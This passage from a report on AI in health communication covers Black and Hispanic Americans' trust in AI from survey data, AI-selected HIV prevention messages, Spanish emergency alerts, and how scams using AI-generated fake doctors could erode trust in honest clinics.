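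All 154,000 Black residents of the Mississippi Delta live more than 25 miles from a hospital rated four or five stars, so a tool that answers medical questions at home could be very useful there. But about 3.8 million Black Americans live in homes without a broadband subscription. Nearly two-thirds of Black adults consider racial bias a major problem in health care, and a third expect AI to make it worse.

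The NAACP also cites the 19% of AI health users who couldn't afford a provider and the higher use of AI for mental health among Black adults. Both match KFF's poll, and the project draws on national datasets, so these are probably KFF's findings rather than independent confirmation. Nearly 23,000 community members contributed to the wider project, but people who take part in health equity work may worry more about bias than those who don't. Sanofi, which calls itself an AI-powered company, also has an interest in the spread of medical AI.

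Even so, the fear of bias seems reasonable, given how medicine has treated Black Americans and how readily models use stereotypes. It is also less widespread than the headline suggests, because if a third of Black adults expect AI to worsen bias, two-thirds expect no change or an improvement, or aren't sure. A Pew survey from December 2022 asked people who saw racial bias in medicine as a problem whether AI would make it better or worse. IT-Online reports that Hispanic adults chose "better" over "worse" by 50% to 19% and White adults by 54% to 12%. Black adults also leaned towards "better". Most people had never used a chatbot for health at that point, so they were predicting how AI would behave rather than describing their own experience.

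The lack of broadband is a reason not to deliver everything through a chatbot. A plain text message doesn't require broadband or training in how to use AI, and an agency can check it before sending. A Delta resident with an old phone may get more help from a well-written reminder with a number to call than from an excellent health assistant she can't open.

#### Mental health

Gore (2026), in *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts*, reports research finding that Black Americans use AI for mental health because other support is hard to get, though they fear the technology is racially biased. For example, a woman who has to wait two months for a therapist might talk to a chatbot even if she suspects its developers didn't have her in mind.

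Privacy may matter too. In KFF's poll, 36% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. That figure covers all health questions and racial groups, but people often find mental health especially hard to discuss.

Black and Hispanic adults are more likely than White adults to use AI for mental health, but they don't have a favourable view of it on balance. In Pew's June survey, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for depression, while 17% thought they did more to help. Asian adults were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected help than harm on any of the questions about loneliness, depression and stress.

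Mistakes about mental health are also less likely to be caught, because only 42% of people who used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional, compared with 58% for physical health. If a chatbot misreads a Black user's anger or grief because of a stereotype, the user may not be seeing a therapist who could notice the error.

### Who wants to be told

Pew Research Center's June survey also asked whether providers should tell people when they use AI for particular tasks. For most tasks, the groups with the most reason to distrust medicine were less likely than others to say yes.

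| Task | White adults who want to be told | Black adults | Hispanic adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 57% | 46% | 60% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 75% | 62% | 69% |
| Explaining lab results | 84% | 65% | 75% |
| Making a diagnosis | 86% | 64% | 72% |

Part of the gap comes from uncertainty. On lab results, 15% of Black adults weren't sure, compared with 7% of White adults. But Black adults were also twice as likely to say no (18% against 9%). Some may think being told would change nothing, and others may care more about whether the result is right than about what explained it. Pew didn't ask about health reminders. Scheduling is perhaps the nearest task, and every group wanted disclosure least for it.

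Clinics still have good reason to tell patients when they use AI. For every task except scheduling, most Black adults wanted to know. Agreeing in a survey that disclosure is unnecessary is also different from finding out later that your clinic hid its use of AI. In the experiment with the CDC's Instagram posts, late discovery damaged trust in the agency, while early labels did not.

People may want control as well as information. Pew Research Center found that about 63% of Americans would like more say over whether AI is used in their care. White adults (60%) were more likely than Black (43%) or Hispanic (40%) adults to feel they had little or no say. A label disclosing AI use gives patients more say only if it comes with a choice, such as a number to text if they would rather hear from a nurse.

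### From AI in general to one message

None of these surveys can predict how Ms Carter, the patient in the earlier example, will respond to a reminder from her clinic. The word "AI" in a survey question might make her think of a chatbot, a robot surgeon or a fake video of a politician. The reminder comes from people she has met, about a test she may already know she needs, and she can ring the clinic to check that it is genuine.

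People's general attitudes toward AI only loosely predict their own behaviour. In Pew's June survey, 21% of the people who felt more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health. KFF found that 77% of adults were worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Most of the people who uploaded this information were also worried about its privacy.

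Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, reports that specific uses make sceptics more trusting of AI. For example, a patient might dislike "AI in health care" but be happy for software to turn a doctor's letter into plain Spanish.

Survey answers may sometimes have little to do with health. *Trends in Perception of Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that Republicans' views became more favourable between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats' became less so. Trends also diverged by age and race. If party loyalty partly shapes the answers, a fall in trust within a group could reflect the news more than anything a clinic has done.

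It is hard to learn what would raise trust by asking people in a survey, because people predict their own reactions to AI badly. In NORC's 2025 survey, about half of adults said that clear sourcing would make them more confident in AI health information, and a third said that nothing would. Some of those who favored clear sourcing might ignore the sources, and some of those who said nothing would help might follow a good reminder without thinking about who wrote it. A clinic would learn more by adding two questions about trust to a real reminder and recording who returns the kit than by relying on another national poll.

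### AI as the editor

Agencies can use AI to find good messages that people and institutions have already posted, instead of having it write new ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Used for Real-Time Selection of Actionable Messages* describes how a team led by Dolores Albarracín of the University of Pennsylvania did this for HIV prevention and testing. The team's software collected posts on these topics from US social media, selected those that gave readers something to do, and kept the ones suitable for men who have sex with men.

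The team tested the system in three ways. A computer analysis confirmed that it chose posts with the intended qualities. In an online experiment, men who have sex with men rated its choices as more actionable, relevant and effective than control messages. In a field experiment with public health agencies and community organisations covering 42 US counties, agencies with access to the AI selection process were substantially more likely to post HIV prevention messages.

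The field result shows that health workers will use material that a machine has found for them. It doesn't show that readers trusted the posts or got tested. The higher ratings in the online experiment are encouraging, but those men were judging messages for a study, and the researchers had chosen the audience by sexuality rather than race.

This use of AI does avoid one problem with AI-written tailoring, because when a post says "we", a member of the community may actually have written it. An agency that reposts it still has to check that the words are true when a health department says them, and that the writer wouldn't mind the repost.

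Messages that a researcher had vetted also did better than unvetted ones, although both beat the controls. The team insists on a brief human check regardless of its effect on ratings, because social media contains plenty of harmful and false health advice, and software that selects messages with a clear call to action could easily pick one that tells people to do something dangerous.

#### When the alternative is no message

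Most experiments compare an AI-written message with a good human-written one, but in an emergency the human-written version may not exist. When Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024, some Spanish-speaking residents had no official alerts in Spanish. For them, the useful comparison would have been between a machine translation and a warning they couldn't read.

A slightly awkward Spanish alert that names the right road and the right time is far better than none. An alert that gets either one wrong is dangerous, since people may act within minutes and have no time to check. An agency can reduce that risk by preparing Spanish templates in advance, with blanks for the place and time, and having a fluent speaker approve them. AI could help write the templates, and staff could fill them in during the storm without using a model to write anything.

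This argument is much stronger for language than for culture, because a family that reads only Spanish can't use an English alert, while a Black family in Asheville can still use one that doesn't mention church.

### Fake doctors and honest messages

Scammers can use the same tools as clinics to create a friendly Black or Hispanic presenter. A scammer could sell a false cure for diabetes through an invented doctor with a familiar accent and a story about her grandmother, which are cues that cultural tailoring relies on. The scammer could also have her cite real medical abuses as a reason to avoid real doctors.

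Social media could be a good way to reach Black and Hispanic audiences. In KFF's May poll, 42% of Hispanic adults and 39% of Black adults said they used it for health information at least monthly. Most Americans (61%) felt confident that they could tell true from false health information there, but the poll didn't test whether they could. Only about a third of the people who used social media for health information said they checked what they found with a health professional every time or most of the time.

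Such a scam could harm honest senders. Someone who has lost money to a fake doctor might start doubting every video that looks artificial, including one from her clinic. She might also become suspicious of the cultural cues themselves and wonder what the sender of a warm message about family and faith wants from her. That suspicion would hurt human-written messages too, and an AI label wouldn't prevent it.

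The drop in trust in the CDC experiment is only a partial guide to the size of this damage, because the posts were accurate and the agency itself was accused of hiding something. The experiment doesn't test whether a fake doctor's lies would make people distrust an honest sender who had no connection to her.

Researchers could test that by showing some Black and Hispanic adults a news report about an AI-generated doctor who sold a false cure, and showing others an unrelated report. Both groups would then get the same reminder, with half of each group getting it from a clinic they already use and half from an agency they don't know. If the report reduced trust only in the unknown agency, clinics could protect themselves by using names and phone numbers that patients recognise. If it also reduced trust in the familiar clinic, even careful local senders would lose trust because of other people's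 scams.
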